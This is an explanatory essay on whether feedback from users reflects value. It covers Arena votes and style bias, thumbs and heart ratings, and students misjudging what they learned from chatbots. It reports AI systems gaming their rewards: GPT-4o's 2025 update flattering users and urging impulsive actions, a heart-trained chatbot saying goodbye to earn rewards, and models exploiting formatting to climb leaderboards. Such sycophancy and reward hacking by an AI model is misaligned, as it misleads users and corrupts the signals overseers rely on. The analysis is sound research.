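As an invented example, suppose people press the button on 10 in every 10,000 tweets they don't value and never on tweets they do. If they press it on 1 in 10,000 of the tweets they retweet, then about 10 per cent of retweeted tweets were not valued. If they press it on 6 in 10,000 of the tweets they click, then about 60 per cent of clicked tweets were not valued. The platform can then weight each behaviour, or combination of behaviours, by how well it indicates value, so designers don't have to choose the weights by hand.

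On Twitter's data, the method ranked retweets as the strongest evidence of value, then replies, then clicks. Epstein and colleagues used quite different methods and also found that reposts matched people's values better than replies did. This agreement is some reason to believe that behaviours differ consistently in how much they reveal about value.

The ratio's denominator is hard to estimate. Logs show how often people press the button after a click, but not how often they press it on tweets they don't value, because nobody has recorded which tweets those are. Milli and colleagues start by assuming that people value half of all tweets. They then compare tweets chosen at random with tweets chosen by the algorithm, assuming that people value more of the algorithm's choices.

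They warn that this second step can go wrong if the algorithm was trained to attract clicks. People will then click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value, and the method may treat the extra clicks as evidence that clicks show value. Clickbait could then score higher than it deserves even after calibration.

The method also depends on what the anchor measures. People press "See less often" on tweets that annoy or bore them, but probably seldom on false tweets that please them. A chatbot's thumbs-down button would likewise miss convincing wrong answers, so the calibrated score would count them as valuable.

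## What do users reward when they rate a language model's answers?

People rate chatbot answers directly by voting, pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choosing the better of two answers, so developers don't have to rely on clicks and reading time. A rating is more deliberate than a click, and people normally give it after seeing the answer, but they may still be rewarding something other than what they learned.

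### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Some of the largest records of such judgments concern answers written by people. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Quora, Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu. Raw vote counts also reflect exposure, so a dull answer to a popular question can get more votes than an excellent answer to an obscure one. The researchers therefore ranked each answer only against others to the same question, and divided each ranking into four levels.

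The main comparison used 3,600 answers, one from each level for each of 900 questions. A language model scored each answer for logic (explicit claims and support for them), affect (appeals to emotion and values) and expression (striking and memorable wording). In a check on 100 questions, its scores agreed closely with human ratings. Answers with more votes tended to score higher on affect and expression, and slightly lower on logic.

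These qualities explain only part of the voting. A model that used them to guess which of four answers had the most votes was right 43.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Ranking answers within a question also doesn't remove every difference in exposure, because earlier answers have longer to collect votes and writers with many followers already have an audience.

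The logic score measures how explicitly an answer argues, not whether the argument is right, so its weak result doesn't mean that voters dislike sound reasoning. A doctor who describes one memorable case may teach readers more than someone who lists five numbered reasons.

People also seem to judge answers differently when they compare two side by side. The researchers asked 100 people to compare answers written by language models with matched answers from the sites. The models' answers relied more on explicit logic, and people judged them less human-like in 93 per cent of comparisons. They still chose the model's answer as the one they would rather like or endorse in 60 per cent. The two kinds of answer differed in other ways too, so logic may not explain this preference. Still, results from public votes may not apply to the paired comparisons that developers use for training.

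### What wins a side-by-side comparison

Public leaderboards are the most visible source of paired comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA.

In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted the ranking for answers' length and formatting, and found that it changed. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a fuller version of the method to French votes. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

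P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + Σ γᵢdᵢ))).

Here r_A and r_B are the ratings of the two models, dᵢ is the difference between their answers on feature i, such as the amount of bold text, and γᵢ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Because each model has its own rating, a good model that uses a lot of bold text doesn't automatically make it seem that users prefer bold text.

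The full analysis covered 127,092 votes on 116 models. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 16.8 per cent higher odds of winning. The odds were 11.0 per cent higher for the same increase in bold text, 8.3 per cent higher for length and 6.8 per cent higher for headings. These effects are small for any single vote. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one standard deviation more bold text raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 52.6 per cent.

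Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single question, more bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning, but after two or more questions the odds were only 3.1 per cent higher. The figure for vocabulary barely changed. Readers can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so people who spend longer with the answers may rely less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

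Style can also be part of an answer's quality. Bold text can mark the main point, and a longer answer may be more complete. When answers were short, greater length was associated with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3 per cent when they were already long. This is consistent with voters wanting a complete answer more than a long one.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, the adjustment for length and formatting lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. If style only distracted raters, adjusting for it should make the ranking agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many such tests. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.717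 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The small drop after adjusting for formatting could be due to chance, but that adjustment clearly didn't bring the ranking much closer to capability. To separate bias from quality, researchers would need to vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators and leading reward models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and prefer longer answers even when the quality is equal. Language models can exploit these preferences to rank higher on leaderboards.

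Users also tend to prefer very positive answers. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral answers, which Arena defined as calm, factual and straightforward, lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These figures don't rule out that cheerful answers are also better in other ways. Still, anyone training a model on such votes should expect it to become more enthusiastic, whether or not its explanations improve.

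There is less evidence that voters reward confidence. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelled by people, describes a vote on Arena for an answer that said a 9-inch round cake tin was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round tin has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI says the answer won because it looked more confident, but doesn't give the voter's reasons. The company also has a commercial interest in criticising unpaid voters, and a single case can't show how common such votes are.

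### How reliable a single vote is

*compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French site, warns that users may vote without reading both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. The opening of an answer can influence them too much, and they may trust a model more because it replies faster.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They chose the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person has a settled preference in every pair and votes for it with probability p, independently each time. The chance of the same choice both times is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. On this simple model, about one vote in five goes against the person's settled preference.

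Many noisy votes can still give a good ranking. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this with answers that its researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Annotators' pairwise comparisons produced a ranking that correlated with the intended order at 0.908, compared with 0.150 when they scored each answer against criteria written by experts. The comparisons also took less time. This strongly supports asking people which of two answers is better, at least when they are annotators doing a job and the answers really differ in quality.

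Averaging votes removes errors only when they point in different directions, as mistakes from carelessness or fatigue do. If most voters like cheerful answers, more votes will only make that preference clearer, and a reward model will learn it more precisely.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Thumbs ratings come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes, so they are less artificial than leaderboard ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) examined whether people approve of conversations that could weaken their own judgment. The study used conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

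They looked for three risks:

- The user could come away with false beliefs, for instance because the chatbot confirms that neighbours are plotting against them.
- The user could hand over a moral judgment, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user could hand over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to someone they have just broken up with.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common of the three severe risks was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

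Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model judged whether each interaction carried a moderate or severe risk. For each of the three risks, the interactions judged to carry it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for rated conversations.

Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when the conversation contained signs that they had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. Some had sent messages the chatbot drafted, then told it they regretted doing so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect a mistake once the user recognises it, but users may keep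 approving of answers that misled them for as long as they hold the false belief.

This evidence covers only people who chose to rate, and they may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation, so the ratings don't identify which answer the user liked. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who discuss personal matters might rate more generously, although the researchers found the same pattern across all subjects. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that people approved because the conversation put their judgment at risk.

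A reward model won't necessarily learn to encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from, which increases its influence, didn't substantially change the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment. The reward model was less likely to favour these answers than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them.

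### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI gave thumbs ratings more influence over training in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

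The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

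A small shift in the balance between rewards can reverse what a model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 3 points higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs make up a share w of the total, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1.

Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 changes flattery's advantage from −0.2 to +0.2, so training encourages flattery instead of discouraging it, even though the main reward still counts for more than twice as much.

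Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, where it compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

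The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite a few people's unease. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. If a model learns to get thumbs-up by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-up will make it look better. The testers could notice something wrong because they judged the behaviour itself. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and will block a release over concerns like the testers', even when the A/B results look good.

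OpenAI's account doesn't prove that thumbs ratings caused the problem. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the new reward. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory can also make sycophancy worse. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

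### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions makes cause and effect clearer, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. That weight was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

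| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, the 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

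The model said goodbye more often because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The goodbye came after a conversation had already gone well, but the model learned to produce goodbyes as if users valued them. In a high-scoring reply to a simple greeting, the chatbot said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly.

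Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. This may not be a loss to users, because many such questions are filler, like "How can I help you further?" But a good tutor also asks questions to find out whether the student has understood. Neither hearts nor a count of question marks can distinguish these two kinds of question.

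Han and colleagues had good reason to trust their reward model before training the chatbot with it. They had used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions received. It still predicted the direction of change after training. But the high correlation did not indicate that the newly trained chatbot would get some of its hearts by ending conversations.

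Rewarding approval and rewarding time spent can have opposite effects on a chatbot. Han and colleagues report that training on heart reactions made their model tend to end conversations, although they don't give average conversation lengths. In 2023, Chai Research trained its chatbots for longer conversations, a goal that discourages goodbyes. Either reward might hurt a student working through a proof, if the chatbot says goodbye before they understand it or keeps them talking after they do.

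### The case for learning from users

Thumbs and hearts leave out most of what a user could tell a developer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much a written remark helps a model improve a faulty answer. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming, and had another model plant errors in them. One kind of error reversed cause and effect, for example by changing a statement that inflation had forced the central bank to raise interest rates into one that higher rates had forced up inflation. The model that had planted the errors and a smaller one then each tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user remark.

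The table shows how often they fixed the planted error, depending on how much the remark told them.

| The user's remark | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is close to a thumbs-down. It improved both models about a third as much as a full correction did, so a developer who keeps only the thumbs-down loses much of the benefit of users' written corrections.

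These remarks were always right, because the model that planted the errors also wrote them. With remarks from real conversations, the larger model resolved the user's complaint 89 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent without seeing the remark, and the smaller model's rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent. These figures are less certain, because a language model judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's. Fewer than half of the real remarks also applied to other users. A remark may state a preference rather than identify a mistake, as when a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

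The experiments tested whether a model could revise an answer, not whether training on many such remarks would improve the model. Liu and colleagues tested training by having a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and training two smaller models on the results. They used feedback from two collections of conversations, which gave four comparisons. Using the complaint raised scores on a test of short questions in three of the four, but lowered them on a test of longer and more complex requests in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8.

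One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that the complex requests already stated clearly what the user wanted. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The scores may also be wrong, because an AI judge gave them. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests on real conversations, an AI judge picked the corrected answer in only 34 to 54 per cent of cases where just one of the two answers had resolved the complaint. But a judge that misses some improvements probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point fall.

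Praise is a riskier training signal than complaints. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. In examples they read, users thanked the chatbot for complying with improper requests, including attempts to get around its safety rules. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise may learn to give in to such requests.

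The strongest evidence in favour of user feedback comes from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, who built a reward model entirely from conversations, without asking anyone to compare answers. In a sample of 10,000 messages that users had sent after receiving an answer, 82 per cent contained no clear feedback, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. The researchers had a language model sort a much larger number of messages by what they implied about the previous answer. After dropping the unclear ones, they had about 186,000 examples at four levels:

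1. The user rejected the answer.
2. The user corrected an error.
3. The user engaged with the answer, for example by asking a relevant follow-up question.
4. The user said they were satisfied.

The reward model learns to estimate the chance that an answer belongs above each level, and its score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If these chances are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7. This score estimates where an answer stands on a fixed scale, unlike a Bradley–Terry score.

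Peng and colleagues compared their reward model with eight others trained on conventional preference data. On a test of whether a reward model chooses a correct answer over a wrong one with a more attractive style, theirs chose correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, and the best of the others 62.8 per cent. On a more general test, theirs scored 86.0 per cent and the best model 95.1. The reward models were built on different language models, so the kind of feedback may not be the only cause of these differences. Even so, the first result counts against the idea that ordinary users reward only style. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often object to long answers that are wrong.

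Training with the reward model also raised a small Llama model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 83.6 to 87.9 per cent, while training with a conventional reward model raised it to 86.7. These problems have right answers, so the gain can't come from flattery or formatting alone.

Some users had complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so the researchers corrected 572 feedback labels, about 0.3 per cent of the data. In tests where refusing was right, the smaller of their two reward models chose the refusal 90.4 per cent of the time with the corrections and 28.5 per cent without them. But the corrections also lowered its accuracy from 97.0 to 72.0 per cent in tests where a harmless request deserved an answer.

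The third level, a relevant follow-up question, is the hardest to justify as a sign of quality. Peng and colleagues included it because explicit praise was rare, and they assumed that such a question meant the user was actively involved. They checked a sample of the labels and found few errors, but this only confirmed that the messages fitted the categories. Nobody asked the users whether they had understood the answer when they asked a new question.

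## Can people tell when they have learned something?

People don't always judge their own learning well. In a well-known classroom experiment, students gave higher ratings to the lesson that taught them less. A developer who replaced the thumbs-up with the question "How much did you learn?" might therefore still not find out whether an answer taught its reader anything.

### A class that taught more and felt worse

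Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran their experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium (forces in balance) and one on fluids. In the passive class, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while students filled in the answers on a handout. In the active class, students attempted the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class.

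After each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the teaching materials. Across 149 students, test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes, while felt learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain in test scores would move an average student from the 50th to the 68th percentile.

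Students also rated the passive teaching more highly and were keener to have all their physics classes taught that way. Of the 17 students Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed and 14 described frustration and confusion. The researchers think students took their own effort as a sign that they were learning badly.

The experiment compares two teaching methods, so it doesn't show that students who felt they had learned more than their classmates had learned less. Students who began the course knowing more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. The test came straight after class, so it couldn't measure how much students remembered later.

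Later results are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern. In courses with a lot of group activity, 67.5 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in courses with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt they learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that medical students may judge their learning better because they are further along in their education, although students' earlier academic performance made no difference to the result within the trial.

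### Do ratings of teachers track learning?

For decades, universities have asked students to rate their teachers. The usual way to check these ratings is a multisection study, in which several teachers teach the same course to separate groups and all the students take the same exam. If ratings track learning, the groups that score highest should also rate their teachers highest.

Peter Cohen's 1981 meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, covered 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and students' achievement. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017), Uttl, White and Gonzalez concluded instead that ratings and learning are unrelated. As quoted in Campus Morning Mail's *It's the learning not the liking that matters*, they attribute the earlier result to small studies and publication bias, and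 say that large studies found little or no correlation.

A study with ten teachers has only ten data points. Even if ratings had nothing to do with learning, about one such study in ten would find a correlation of 0.43 or higher by chance. If journals favour striking results, the average published correlation will be too high. Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, also link the size of the correlations to researchers' conflicts of interest.

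Wright and Jenkins-Guarnieri (2011) are more favourable to ratings. They combined nine earlier meta-analyses, covering 193 studies, and found a small-to-medium overall effect. But combining meta-analyses doesn't remove any publication bias they share.

Cohen also found that the correlation was larger when students knew their final grades before rating the teacher. Perhaps the grades showed them how much they had learned, or perhaps students with good grades rated the teacher higher out of gratitude.

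End-of-course exams can also be misleading if teachers prepare students narrowly for them. Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by following students into later courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in the current course tended to get better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses.

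*Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors* (Michela Braga and colleagues, 2014) found something similar at Bocconi University in Milan. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings, although ratings from classes with many high-ability students were more accurate. Students who rate a course when it ends can judge how well it prepared them for the exam, but they haven't yet had to build on what they learned.

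### Why the feeling misleads

One explanation is that people mistake fluent delivery for their own understanding. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2013) in which people watched a short video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. People who saw the awkward lecturer expected to remember less, but they remembered just as much.

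In the physics classes, students who called the instructor effective rated their own learning 0.51 standard deviations higher. Once the researchers accounted for this, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treat "effective" as a measure of fluency, which is debatable, because students who feel they have learned a lot will naturally call the instructor effective. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader who judges by fluency will overrate many of their answers.

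People also tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how each one worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. The drop was much smaller for facts such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can check at once whether they know a name. With a zip, people can picture it closing and feel that they understand it without knowing how the teeth lock.

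Interesting digressions can harm learning by misleading readers about the topic of a text. In *How seductive details do their damage*, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer (1998) gave students a text on how lightning forms, with or without vivid digressions on subjects such as people struck by it. Students who read the digressions recalled fewer of the main ideas and did worse on new problems. The harm was greater when the digressions came at the beginning than at the end, which suggests that readers had organised the rest of the text around the wrong topic. This fits the reef experiment, where marking the digressions as a separate topic restored students' scores. Neither result shows that digressions make readers feel they have learned more, though readers may rate a text more highly because it is interesting.

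### Clarity as a signal to stop thinking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), argues that a false sense of understanding can also stop people from discovering their mistake. His argument has four steps:

1. People can't investigate everything, so they need some way to decide when to stop thinking about a question.
2. They use the feeling of clarity, the sense that things have fallen into place, as a sign that they have understood enough.
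3. Other people and institutions can produce this feeling without providing any understanding.
4. They can therefore get people to accept ideas that would not survive further thought.

Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain a confusing world with one hidden plot, and the simple scores that bureaucracies use to make complicated values easy to compare.

Experimental evidence supports the second step. Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn (2008), in *Evidence that judgments of learning are causally related to study choice*, had people learn word pairs over two rounds. People practised some pairs more in the first round and others more in the second. By the end, they remembered both sets about equally well but felt surer of the pairs they had practised more in the first round. When they could choose which pairs to study again, they favoured those they felt less sure of. People's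 sense of what they knew therefore influenced when they stopped studying, even when that sense was wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues' results support the third step, since better delivery alone made people more confident. The fourth step is less certain, because people can easily lose a false sense of clarity. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less confident once they had to write an explanation, and a conspiracy theorist's audience might too if someone asked how the plot worked. But people who feel they already understand have little reason to ask themselves such questions.

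Good explanations also feel clear, so readers who distrusted every clear answer would reject good explanations along with bad ones. Nguyen's argument suggests that developers can't tell from clarity ratings which clear answers are deceptive, but it gives no reason to think that most of them are.

Nguyen is mainly concerned with manipulation, but training on ratings could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If readers give high ratings to whatever feels clear, a model will learn to write explanations that feel clear, whether or not they are sound.

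### Trials of learning with language models

Researchers have begun to compare what people learn from language models with what they think they learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam on similar ones without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes.

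In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students could use AI in only half the sessions. All students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions designed to make students think. One had students explain ideas to their future selves, one asked them to compare alternatives, and one gave hints. The study was small, with 85 participants across the four versions.

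In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. Participants learned about a topic from an AI summary or from ordinary web search, then wrote advice based on what they had learned.

| Study | Comparison | Measured result | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Standard chatbot against no AI | Exam scores 17% lower | No significant difference in learning or exam performance |
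| Bastani and colleagues | Hint-giving tutor against no AI | No significant difference in exam scores | They had done better on the exam |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI allowed against AI forbidden | Scores 7.2 percentage points higher at once, 3.9 a week later | Students with AI estimated its effect about right; those without overestimated it |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Standard chatbot against three other versions | Lowest learning | High understanding |
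| Melumad and Yun | AI summary against web search | Sparser, less original advice | Their knowledge was shallower |

Practice scores in Turkey would have been a poor guide to learning. Students with the standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than students who had no AI, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher, but neither group did better on the exam.

Many students with the standard chatbot just asked it for the answer. GPT-4 was correct only 51 per cent of the time, but the researchers found that its errors weren't the main reason for the lower exam scores. They think students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and didn't work through the problems themselves. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which could make relying on them even more tempting.

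*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives details of the students' own estimates. The evidence that students overrated the tutor is fairly strong, because they thought they had done better on the exam, but their scores were almost identical to those of students without AI. The evidence about the standard chatbot is weaker. Its users didn't report learning significantly less, but the survey was too imprecise to rule out that they had noticed part of the loss.

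The undergraduates' gain is encouraging but modest. The first test had five questions, so 7.2 percentage points is about a third of a question. Essays they wrote a week later without AI were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations. Students used AI mostly to explain concepts. The few who had it do their writing showed smaller gains a week later than those who worked with it. But students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain this.

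Other trials also give conflicting results:

- Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report randomised experiments with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic, people did worse on their own and gave up more often than people who had never had the help.
- Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.
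- *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines for learning about debated topics. The 194 participants showed no significant difference in learning, although chatbot users spent more time with their tool.
- *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects of language models on achievement.

These results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the model explains the work or does it for the student. A developer would then need to know how people used an answer as well as what it contained.

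Students' reports of how engaged they felt aren't a reliable sign of learning either. KQED describes a trial at Harvard in which physics students with an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as students in an ordinary class, in less time, and felt more engaged. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another study in which students who used ChatGPT reported more cognitive engagement but scored lower than students who used traditional methods.

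The students who rely most on AI may be the worst judges of what they have learned. *You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study of 88 students, some of whom used GPT-4o while solving problems. Among these users, the heaviest scored lower on a later test but reported more learning and satisfaction. This is only a correlation, and weaker students may have needed more help. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports a comparison of 26,000 Chinese students in which AI users scored about 20 per cent lower on exams than non-users, and the same caution applies.

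### When people judge their learning well

People judge their learning more accurately after trying to recall or use what they learned. Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky (1991) showed this by having people study word pairs and rate how likely they were to remember the second word of each pair when they saw the first. People rated some pairs right after studying them and others after studying different pairs. The delayed ratings were more accurate, which Nelson and Dunlosky called the "delayed-JOL effect" (JOL stands for judgment of learning).

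The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called gamma. Take all the cases where a person later remembered one pair and forgot another, and had given them different ratings. Then

G = (C − D)/(C + D),

where C is the number of cases in which the remembered pair had the higher rating and D is the number in which it had the lower one. Gamma averaged 0.38 for immediate ratings and 0.90 for delayed ones. Put another way, the remembered pair had the higher rating about 69 per cent of the time with immediate ratings and 95 per cent with delayed ones.

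People still have a pair in mind straight after studying it, so it seems easy to remember. Later, they have to try to recall it, and they can judge what they know by whether they succeed. Explaining an idea may work in a similar way. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' study, students who explained ideas to their future selves had the closest match between how well they felt they understood and how well they did on the test, though they also found the task more demanding. Students learned the most with the hint-giving version, but their sense of their own understanding was less accurate.

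Confidence can also rise with knowledge when satisfaction doesn't. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) compared workshops in which students took part in an experiment and analysed their own data with workshops that used existing data. Students in the first kind had greater knowledge and confidence, but did not give better evaluations or report greater satisfaction. The study had only 39 participants, but it suggests that asking people what they can now do may be more informative than asking whether they liked the lesson.

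People who learned from AI summaries also seem to have judged correctly that their knowledge was shallower. infoDOCKET's *AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators found these learners' advice less helpful and less informative, without knowing where it came from. The learners may have judged their knowledge by effort, since they felt less invested in what they were learning. Effort was a useful guide here, but it misled the physics students, who took their struggle as a sign of failure.

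Taking a test doesn't always correct people's estimates. The Turkish students gave theirs after the exam, yet those who had used the tutor still thought it had improved their performance. They hadn't seen their marks, and they couldn't know how they would have done without it. Contractor and Reyes' students also gave their estimates after a test, but those who had used AI came close to its true average effect. They may have been right partly because students tend to expect AI to help, and in that experiment it did. But students without access expected an even larger benefit, so using it may have made the others more realistic.

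A self-test is a more reliable guide to what readers know now than to whether another answer would have taught them more. It also can't show whether what they learned is true, since people can perfectly recall a false explanation.

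## Can preference data be collected so that it separates value from appeal?

People's ratings of an answer reflect both what they gained from it and whatever else made it appealing. Developers could try to separate the two by changing which answers people compare, what they rate, or when they rate it. How well this works depends on what can't be determined from ordinary comparisons.

### What choices leave undetermined

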